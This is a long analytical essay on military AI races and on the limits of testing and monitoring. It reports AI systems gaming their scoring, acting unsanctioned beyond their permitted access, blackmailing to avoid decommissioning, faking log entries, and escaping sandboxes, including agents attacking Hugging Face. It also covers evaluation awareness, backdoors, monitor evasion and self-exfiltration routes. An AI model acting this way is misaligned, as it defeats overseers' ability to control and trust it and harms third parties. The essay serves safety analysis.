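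Still, the Chinese requests resemble Hegseth's strategy in that both armed forces buy from commercial suppliers, prefer short projects and want AI agents for cyber work and command. The requests don't show how much testing a product must pass before soldiers use it.

### What Chinese military writers fear

Chinese specialists are less confident in military AI than the procurement lists suggest. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of them, and defence-industry engineers or researchers wrote another 16. Many of the specialists worry that AI that nobody can explain, predict or control could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on Chinese troops.

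They also write openly about the limits of testing. Some say that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face in war, that trials are expensive and can be dangerous, and that China lacks the standards to guide them. Others want every part of a weapons network tested separately and then as part of the whole, so a drone would have to pass tests both alone and in its swarm.

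Criticising the PLA can damage a career in China, which makes such complaints more credible. But Bresnick warns that many of the writers have no access to secret programmes, and doesn't claim that they influence policy. The articles also predate the military's rush to adopt DeepSeek. They show that people in the Chinese military world know about the control problem, but knowing about it doesn't guarantee caution. The Pentagon has published similar worries for years and still produced the January memo.

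The same articles also show how Chinese experts see the rivalry. Bresnick told Lawfare's podcast that Americans fear China is catching up, while Chinese experts fear they are still behind and that the gap may be growing. If both sides believe they are losing ground, both have a reason to hurry, whoever is ahead.

### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

China has said it wants to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It could achieve this industrial goal without trying to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does. They also see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "is almost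 entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

That claim is too strong as a prediction. Rendall and colleagues limit their judgement to what is publicly visible, and cite a report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. They also warn that China may start racing if it becomes convinced that the United States already is. A state can also lose control of a system much weaker than superintelligence, such as the cyber agent in the opening case.

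Sheehan (2024) found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, though it remained entangled with competition and technological progress. In 2025 China had a new national counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, built by several leading Chinese AI figures. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* and expect it to face substantial obstacles at home.

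In China, "AI safety" also covers political obedience. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked three approved chatbots to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture, a subject that the sample test questions in a Chinese safety standard list under "undermining national unity". Two of the chatbots gave stock replies with no information about programmes. A Chinese model can therefore do well on a part of a safety test that doesn't measure whether people can control it. Hegseth's memo confuses safety with politics in a milder way. Under the heading of "responsible AI", it mainly calls for models free of "ideological 'tuning'" and of limits on lawful military use.

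The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed how Chinese officials talk about loss of control. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* translated much of the Chinese reaction. The science ministry's newspaper prominently reported, in neutral language, that AI agents had attacked a company without any human telling them to, and asked how people could detect such behaviour in time. A researcher at an institute under the industry ministry recommended treating every agent as a potential insider threat, with restricted privileges and automatic cut-offs.

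Other outlets gave the story a patriotic angle because Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the attack. On August 30 a commentary channel of the state broadcaster accused Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue, and called for a scientific definition of safety that both countries could accept. ChinaTalk judges that Beijing knows the danger will reach China eventually but doesn't yet see it as urgent. None of this commentary addresses whether the PLA restricts its agents as the researcher recommends.

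### Which country is likelier to have the accident?

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, argued in the 2023 Foreign Affairs article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China. They cite a 2022 survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. They attribute this optimism to censorship, under which the public rarely hears about disasters and so can't demand that anyone learn from them. They add that a country trying to overtake the leader usually accepts more risk than the leader does.

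Their other main argument rests on China's record in emergencies. The government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months. It then spent $850 million on a system to prevent another cover-up, but still took weeks to admit that COVID-19 could spread between people. In the 1990s, local officials hid the spread of HIV through contaminated blood, and many of them were later promoted. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley says that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and rarely manage to alert the public.

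This record is strong evidence about what happens after an accident. If an AI had begun copying itself between networks, it could be too late to contain it after four months of silence. Bresnick's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, published by CSET, supports this part of the case. It reports that Beijing is reluctant to manage military crises with the United States and that Chinese experts fear AI could make a conflict escalate out of control.

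The evidence about where an accident would start is weaker. Surveys of the public are poor evidence of what weapons engineers think, and the engineers whose writing Bresnick read were worried. Drexel and Kelley concede that the United States runs a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in new capabilities, but they reply that China can copy or steal advanced models and strip out their safety features. That is plausible, but the original developer usually runs the most capable version first.

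Their contrast between the two countries is also out of date. In 2023 they wrote that the American government and Silicon Valley were years into a backlash against moving fast and breaking things, while China still embraced that approach. Three years later, Hegseth praised "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement".

The best-known escapes from test environments in 2026 were American too. ChinaTalk mentions OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which got out of its sandbox and reached the internet. Both incidents happened at companies, not in government programmes, and the companies disclosed them. Outsiders might never hear of a similar accident at a Chinese laboratory, so the two countries can't be ranked by their known incidents. Part of Hegseth's strategy is in classified annexes, and an accident in one of those American programmes could also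 stay secret for some time.

On balance, Drexel and Kelley make a good case that China would handle an accident worse than the United States would, but they don't show that China is more likely to have one.

Russia might also release an AI it cannot control, although it isn't at the forefront of AI. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand", which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They suggest that such automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. In 2017 Russia attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malware that spread to computers around the world. Neither case involved modern AI, but both show a willingness to deploy something that would be hard to call back.

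### Will armed forces hold back by themselves?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and others have argued that armed forces have selfish reasons to be cautious about AI. A weapon that might not follow orders or might hit its own side is useless to a commander, so militaries have an incentive to test new systems thoroughly and adopt them slowly. On this view, the race models exaggerate the danger because they are based on the assumption that cutting safety brings a military advantage.

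Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, killing three people. CNAS says such incidents led to decades of investment in testing, which worked reasonably well for conventional software. Chinese writers, like Horowitz, say that soldiers won't use systems they don't trust. Bresnick writes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised command may also limit its use of AI advice.

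Pentagon leaders agree that their department has been slow, but regard this as a fault. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says the department has historically used too little AI. The January memo makes the under secretary responsible for setting up the Barrier Removal Board. So the institutional caution that Horowitz relies on is real, but the department's leaders are trying to remove it.

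They have had some success. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI, had 80,000 daily users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder. The department has about three million civilian and military staff, so roughly half may now use it on a given day. Much of this use is office work, but The Decoder reports that it extends to military planning and combat operations. Slow adoption can no longer be assumed, at least for software that people use through a web page.

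Militaries may stay cautious about AI in weapons for longer than about AI in office work. A general who lets staff write briefings with AI may still refuse to give it control of missiles. This caution works best against faults that people can see, such as a drone that crashes in every third trial. A misaligned system can get past it by passing its trials and going wrong only when conditions change. In war, as CNAS points out, an enemy will be trying to disrupt the system. A more capable system will look better in trials and can do more damage with the wrong goal, so commanders would put the most trust in the misaligned systems that could do the most harm.

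### From ambition to lower safety

Taken literally, the American documents show leaders giving up safeguards in advance by setting deadlines that leave little time for testing and creating a board that can waive requirements. The documents don't show that any particular system went into service with less testing than it needed. Records of the waivers the board has granted and the number of days each model spent in trials would be far better evidence than the strategy's language. The evidence on China lacks even rules like these. China's purchase requests show ambition, but they are equally consistent with careful trials or no trials.

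One country's ambition can still lower safety by how its rival reacts. Probasco and colleagues concluded from the PLA's three-to-six-month deadlines that the United States should speed up its own military purchasing, though they also called for responsible adoption and for talks with China. A Chinese analyst who reads Hegseth's memo could reasonably recommend that Beijing speed up too, and neither recommendation would depend on knowing whether the other country had skipped any tests.

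## How far can testing show that an AI will stay under control?

The safety a government loses by skipping a test depends on what the test would have shown. Testing can reveal a great deal about conventional weapons software. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software caused it to miss an incoming Scud missile, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Such errors are in rules that people wrote, so engineers can trace them, correct them and check the correction.

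Neural networks, which underlie the most capable AI systems, have no such rules to read. Developers train a network on data instead of programming it, and its behaviour comes from up to trillions of learned numbers acting together. *Off Target*, a CNAS working paper on what this means for national security, describes predicting how a large network will react across varied situations as prohibitively difficult. So testers have to choose situations to put the system in, watch what it does and infer how it will behave in others.

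Showing that an AI rarely fails takes many trials, even when the trials aren't misleading. If a fault appears at random in one use out of 1,000, a series of 300 trials has about a 74% chance of missing it. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. A computer may run that many simulated trials quickly, but people have to decide which situations to include, and the arithmetic holds only if those situations are a fair sample of what the system will meet in service. A deadline like the Pentagon's 30 days probably reduces mostly the time people have to choose those situations.

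### Two ways to learn the wrong goal

Reward hacking happens when a system finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task. In one experiment, people trained a robot arm to grasp objects by watching it through a camera and giving feedback. The arm learned to put itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp and so earned the reward. It would also have passed a test that used the same camera. An intelligence agency that rewards a model whenever analysts rate its reports highly could end up with a model that is very good at sounding rigorous.

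CNAS thinks recent training methods make this more likely. Until late 2024, models got most of their abilities from learning to predict text, which doesn't directly reward finishing a task. A growing share of progress now comes from reinforcement learning, which does reward it and so reinforces any shortcut that scores well. Anthropic researchers found that models that had learned to cheat on some tasks became more likely to sabotage and deceive in others. Standard safety training improved their behaviour only on prompts similar to those used in that training. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable kept it from leading to sabotage and deception, apparently because they no longer learned to treat cheating as breaking the rules.

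Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the reward is exactly right. Researchers trained an agent to get through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. The agent reached it every time. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end instead of to the coin. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and no number of trials on the original courses could have revealed the difference.

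The remedy looks easy in this case because moving the coin is an obvious change to try. Many things accompany success when a military system is trained, and testers would have to guess which of them the system had learned to pursue. If every exercise ends when one side wins the engagement, a system that has learned only to win engagements will score the same as one that has learned to win them without widening the war.

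Making an AI more capable can make it more reliable, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal. A targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things, for example, gets better at finding them as its makers improve it. CNAS adds that a misaligned system's errors are more likely to compound, because they all serve the same wrong objective, and that the system is more likely to resist correction.

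Even a model that someone has deliberately tampered with can appear safe in tests. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared and harmfully after that. These models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. CNAS concludes that, for high-stakes uses, a buyer needs to know how a model was trained as well as how it behaves. A government that builds on stolen weights will rarely know how they were trained.

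The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment in its lexicon by whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". The agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin met that standard until someone moved the coin.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike the robot arm, large language models can recognize that they are being tested, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about tests and deception. The worry about this "evaluation awareness" is that a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, so the results would overstate how well it behaves outside tests.

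Signs that AI models recognise when they are being tested rose sharply in 2025. On some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4 indicated in less than 10% of cases that it might be in a test. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in more than 80%. When Anthropic suppressed parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more, so at least some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on suspecting that it was being tested.

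The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, published the latest figures on December 2 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to Chinese news coverage in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

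Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it counts only transcripts in which the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Anthropic judged this using tools that read some of the model's internal activity. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36% (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

These percentages can't be read as a trend from 80% to 96%, because the tests and the ways of counting differ. A model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is. But counts based on what models write can be too low, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

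*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. It gave 12 models 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked closed questions about which kind each record was. A model's score for a record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. When one record of each kind was picked at random, the weakest models gave the test record the higher score 76% of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

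That shows what models can do when asked, and the question itself may suggest to them that they are being tested. It doesn't show how often they consider the possibility of a test during a task. The models also tended to mistake real use for tests. In a side experiment with six models, about half of their answers classed real coding sessions as tests.

A government cannot work out from these numbers how far to discount a pass. At the bad extreme, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Suppose such a model would misbehave in 5% of real uses. If it recognises 80% of its tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of runs, and if it recognises 96%, they will see it in 0.2%. At the other extreme, the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises the test, so its awareness does not distort the results. Anthropic tells its models to aim for this, but cheema complains that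 the company published little or nothing about how far awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### When the model mistakes reality for a test

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nothing it encounters is real. In July 2026 UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

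Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people if the researchers asked it directly, so mistaking real people for simulated ones can't be the whole explanation. The researchers recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thought it was in a simulation.

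In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, leading models with access to a fictional company's email regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being decommissioned. Critics reasonably called the scenario unrealistic, and researchers have so far seen milder misbehaviour in actual use than in experiments. But misbehaviour in contrived tests still matters for military AI. Armed forces regularly run exercises, often on the same equipment they would use in war, and a model that behaves recklessly in exercises is dangerous if it can't reliably tell them from war.

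Making tests more realistic can make them harder for models to recognise. UK AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models suspected a test much less often there than in the standard tool it was based on. CNAS wants national security agencies to build something similar for their own systems, like the cyber ranges where they practise attack and defence. But more realistic tests can be harder to contain. UK AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming. These changes make the tests safer, but may also make them easier for a model to recognise.

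### Why military systems are harder to test

Secrecy keeps out people who would notice what insiders missed. Several of Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to the company's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it came across a fourth set of events only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator. In a classified programme, few outsiders would ask for the transcripts. The developer's engineers, who know the model best, may not have clearance to see what the military uses it for.

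A rival will also be trying to disrupt the system. If it works out that an agent has learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, it will move the coin.

The usual training also suits military work badly. Developers have mostly tried to make models helpful, honest and harmless, while armed forces and intelligence agencies need systems that keep secrets, deceive opponents and sometimes help to use force. A military model may need to lie to an enemy but must not lie to its own commander, so testers have to check that it recognises who has authorised what, including when orders are garbled or forged. CNAS notes that developers have begun to train models on explicit hierarchies of authority, and compares the task to what agencies ask of human officers. But agencies have much more experience of vetting people, and a model, unlike a person, can be copied onto a thousand computers with the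 same flaw.

CNAS also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators may affect models trained on them. There is some evidence that examples of misaligned behaviour in training data contribute to misalignment, but little research on whether a military setting makes it worse. The idea is therefore worth testing, but the evidence for it is still weak.

Khlaaf and West object, more basically, that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the standards that went with them. Traditional safety engineering starts from a defined use and an accepted level of risk, and requires evidence that the system stays within that level. Their criticism is fair for a general-purpose model that both writes briefings and plans operations, because nobody has defined what it must not get wrong. Defining the use would tell testers what to test, but it wouldn't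 solve the problem of the coin, since that agent's use was already well defined.

### What testing can still do

Testing is much better at finding faults than at showing there are none. It has found many, and developers have since reduced some of them. CNAS describes OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as especially prone to reward hacking, and reports that both companies later released more capable models that misbehaved less. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research when four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory.

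The improvement has been uneven. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share the problem. AISI warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 less inclined to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. But the company also measured more test awareness in this model than in its recent predecessors, so some of the improvement may come from the model recognising the test. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI have already disagreed about this for earlier models. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they differed on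 whether newer ones did better because of training or because they recognised the test.

An AI can behave better than its predecessors and still pose more risk. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it considered the model its best aligned so far. The model was also more capable, and people used it with less supervision. In September 2026 the company raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low", citing the incidents in cyber tests (Anthropic, *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, 2026). Such ratings are judgements informed by tests and aren't based on a measured threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls them "a function of vibes", though he tentatively accepts the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2.

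Staged trials avoid some of these problems. An agency can start a model on a narrow job with little access, compare its behaviour with the test results, and widen its role only if the two match. Real work is harder to mistake for a test, and limited access keeps early errors small. Staged trials work poorly for faults that appear only once the model has wide authority, and for harm that nobody can undo. CNAS singles out two such cases: a model that copies itself to outside systems, and a model that helps build its successors and passes its flaws on to them.

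For those cases, limits on access matter more than the model's test record. A model with no route to the internet and no authority to act is much less dangerous, whatever its goals. CNAS recommends testing these limits directly. A red team, people who play the attacker, gets the access the model would have and tries to do harm without the safeguards catching it. Because the red team stands in for a model that is working against its operators, the result doesn't depend on how the real model behaves under observation.

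It matters whether the red team is as capable as the model. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do, though it judged the model roughly in line with the existing trend. Safeguards that hold against a skilled human team might not hold against a model whose limits are unknown. A military in a hurry will also want to relax these safeguards, as the previous section described.

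Monitoring is meant to catch what tests miss. People or software watch a system's actions and outputs while it works, and can block an action or call in a human reviewer. Developers now commonly use one AI model to check another, including the reasoning the second model writes before it acts. CNAS advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so that the checker is less likely to share the flaws of the model it checks. It also warns against punishing a developer because a model's written reasoning shows bad intentions. The developer might then train the model to stop writing them down, and the agency would lose its warning.

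Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. An agency that approved a system because its monitoring worked would have to test the monitoring again each time it installed a new model. Under the Pentagon's current policy, that could mean retesting within 30 days of every release.

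## By what routes could an uncontrolled AI get out of a state programme?

Tests and monitoring will miss some faults, and the harm a missed fault can do depends on what the AI can reach. An AI could get out of a state programme while engineers are still testing it, or while it is attacking a rival's network. It could start interacting with a rival's systems too fast for people to follow. A thief could steal a copy. An agency could also grow to depend on the AI so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off.

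### Escape before any decision to release

To measure how much damage a model could do, testers have to turn off the safeguards that would stop it from trying. So a developer may run its most capable model with its weakest safeguards before anyone has approved the model for any use. If the test environment has a gap, the model could get out without anyone deciding to release it.

An AI could break out during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. The company had set up the test so that the agents would work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and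 obtained some private data. They then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the attack.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

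The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to trick the scoring program into passing them. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on. They believed the program would check how they had found their answers, but it didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. METR found small faked entries in about 7% of the records it examined, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A large escape can therefore result from an AI's persistence at an impossible task, without any hostility to humans.

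The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents under investigation did, but it can't explain why OpenAI was so slow to notice.

OpenAI's timeline of how its agents hacked Hugging Face shows one possible route. On May 12, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what the messages meant. The company closed some of the gaps and resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents were communicating again. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced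 it on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion a day later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI hadn't known what its agents were doing.

Much of this would also apply to a state programme. A cyber agency builds hacking tools, so it would routinely run models without the usual safeguards. At OpenAI, one team's observations did not reach the people who needed them, and in a classified programme the rules may forbid teams from sharing what they see. But a state can keep such work on a physically separate network, which is a stronger barrier than the software controls that failed at OpenAI.

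The attack also ended fairly easily because the model was still running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop the tests and lock away the weights. A state could do the same, but only after it noticed the attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI were cooperating within days. If the agents had come from a Chinese military laboratory, Hugging Face would probably have treated the intrusion as a Chinese attack, and the laboratory would have had good reasons to say nothing.

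The US Army already has agents in internal deployment. DefenseScoop, a defence news site, reported in August that Army Cyber Command had set up a task force in April to build agents for jobs that include "hunting" in the Defense Department's network. The agents train in a sandbox before they work on the Army's part of the network under human supervision, according to the site's article *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says that none "have strayed to this point". His statement is reassuring only if the command would know when an agent had strayed, and OpenAI's leaders might have said the same about their own agents in June.

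Competition matters most when a fault appears and someone has to decide whether to stop. OpenAI said in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". It doesn't say that it had resumed testing so quickly because of rivals, but a laboratory that fears falling behind will find a long pause hard to accept. The most useful precaution is probably a rule, made in advance, that all testing stops after any unexplained contact between agents or with the internet until someone has explained it. An easier precaution is to let agents report that a task is impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed during the incident came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

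METR has documented dozens of similar incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, though most were presumably much smaller. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this "major warning shot" might be the last.

### Cyber agents that go beyond their targets

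A state can also send an agent out on purpose and then lose control of where it goes. Army Cyber Command wants to build agents that attack an enemy's computers largely by themselves, under a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about the programme that The Intercept obtained. The programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and its agents would "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently.

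ECHOTRIBBLE is still at an early stage. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found in public records that companies had submitted 65 proposals and that the Army and its partner organisation chose one on October 8, with a contract to follow. According to slides from June, a prototype was due around November 23, roughly six months after the start of work. That date has probably slipped, since there was no contract in early October. The project therefore shows what the Army wants, but outsiders don't yet know whether a company can deliver it.

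According to the documents, the software "must operate with minimal human oversight", although the Army could program in some "predefined triggers" for what to attack and where. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), which summarises Biddle's report, says that the agents would spread from device to device almost like a computer worm. They would report back as little as possible and erase themselves at the end. In one of the Army's examples, software on a laptop makes copies of itself for the other devices on the same network.

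These features make sense for a secret attack, because an agent that often contacts its owner is easier to catch. They would also make a faulty agent very hard to recall. Operators who rarely hear from an agent won't know that it has gone wrong, and if they do find out, they may not know how many copies exist. The rivalry shapes the design, since better defences on one side push the other to build agents that communicate less.

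The plan to reach "air-gapped" systems, which have no outside connection, could remove another safeguard. Agents based on large models usually depend on a data centre to run the model, so the owner can stop them by shutting off that service. An agent inside an air-gapped network would have to carry its own model, which would need to be smaller and so probably less capable, but the owner could not shut it down remotely.

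David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous". Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm and used to work for the US government, objected more specifically that an agent may hit its target but do damage on the way. If an enemy ran an operation through the computers of an American water utility, the agent might take down the utility too. It could do this without any goals of its own, just by taking the most direct path. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, added that current AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea.

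The Army didn't answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. A week before his story appeared, Eubank told a conference that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop", according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). His statement must refer to the agents the command already runs, and it is hard to reconcile with ECHOTRIBBLE's requirement for minimal oversight. Officials also say adversaries already use such agents against the United States, and that the technology is too powerful to leave unused. They may be right about the adversaries, but that doesn't explain why the agents should copy themselves.

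The best protection would be limits that the agent can't reason its way around. An ordinary program could control the agent, refusing to run it outside a list of approved networks and deleting it on a fixed date. Such limits can fail, as the computer worm Stuxnet showed when it spread far beyond its target. Banning self-copying would probably improve safety more, but the agent would reach fewer targets.

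### Rival systems that react to each other

Automated systems can each work as designed and still produce a result that none of their owners wanted. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash. According to a joint report by US market regulators later that year, a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, which were in effect bets on the level of the stock market. The program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price.

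High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on to each other, which raised the total volume and made the selling program sell faster. In one 14-second period the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Economists still argue about how much the selling program contributed to the fall in price, but no person could have followed the trading as it happened.

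Cyber agents that are allowed to strike back could also escalate against each other. Suppose an American agent answers any intrusion with 1.5 times as much activity as it detects, and a Chinese agent answers with 0.6 times as much. Each full exchange multiplies the activity by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 25 exchanges only about 7% remains. Now suppose a software update raises the Chinese figure to 0.8. Each exchange then multiplies the activity by 1.2, and after 25 exchanges, or about four minutes at ten seconds each, it is 95 times its starting level.

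In this example, neither country could find a fault in its agent by testing it alone. Both numbers determine whether the exchange dies down or grows, and each country knows only its own number.

The US Army is preparing for attacks at this speed. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes an April exercise about an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific. The 14 participating companies had to consider thousands of autonomous cyberattacks arriving at once, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. The exercise led to Project Griffin, which is to build defensive agents that respond together with a human operator. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents might one day respond "even autonomously", DefenseScoop reports. Eubank said the main lesson for the command was that it had to "determine risk acceptance" for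 agents. Breaking Defense takes this to mean that agents may have to make some high-stakes decisions that only people make today. A state that waits for a person's approval can lose if its rival's attack takes seconds.

The analogy with 2010 probably exaggerates the danger. Trading programs all meet in the same market, whereas a defensive cyber agent can work mostly by blocking and repairing things on its own network, which gives a rival's agent little to react to. At Hugging Face, the company's own AI agents helped its security team stop OpenAI's agents, and the conflict went no further. The risk is much greater for agents that are allowed to attack computers elsewhere, and greater still if their warnings feed into decisions about conventional or nuclear weapons.

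Such an exchange of attacks would be harder to stop than the 2010 flash crash. The Chicago futures exchange could pause trading for everyone at once, but nobody can pause the systems of two rival states, and a state that pauses only its own may leave its networks undefended. A state can still prepare on its own by letting its agents defend its networks at full speed but requiring a person's approval for any action outside them. The approval requirement delays only counterattacks, which are usually less urgent than defence.

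### Stolen or leaked weights

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the model's abilities but not necessarily its safeguards. The rival can remove the safeguards built into the model, and may not get the monitoring software, the records of failed tests or the engineers who know which tasks the model does badly.

Model weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta released its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. That model was weak by today's standards and no state was involved. But intelligence agencies have also lost dangerous software, including a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency.

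An AI could also steal its own weights by copying itself to computers that its operators don't control, which is called self-exfiltration. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access while trying to pass a test. That kind of access would be useful to an AI trying to copy itself. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights.

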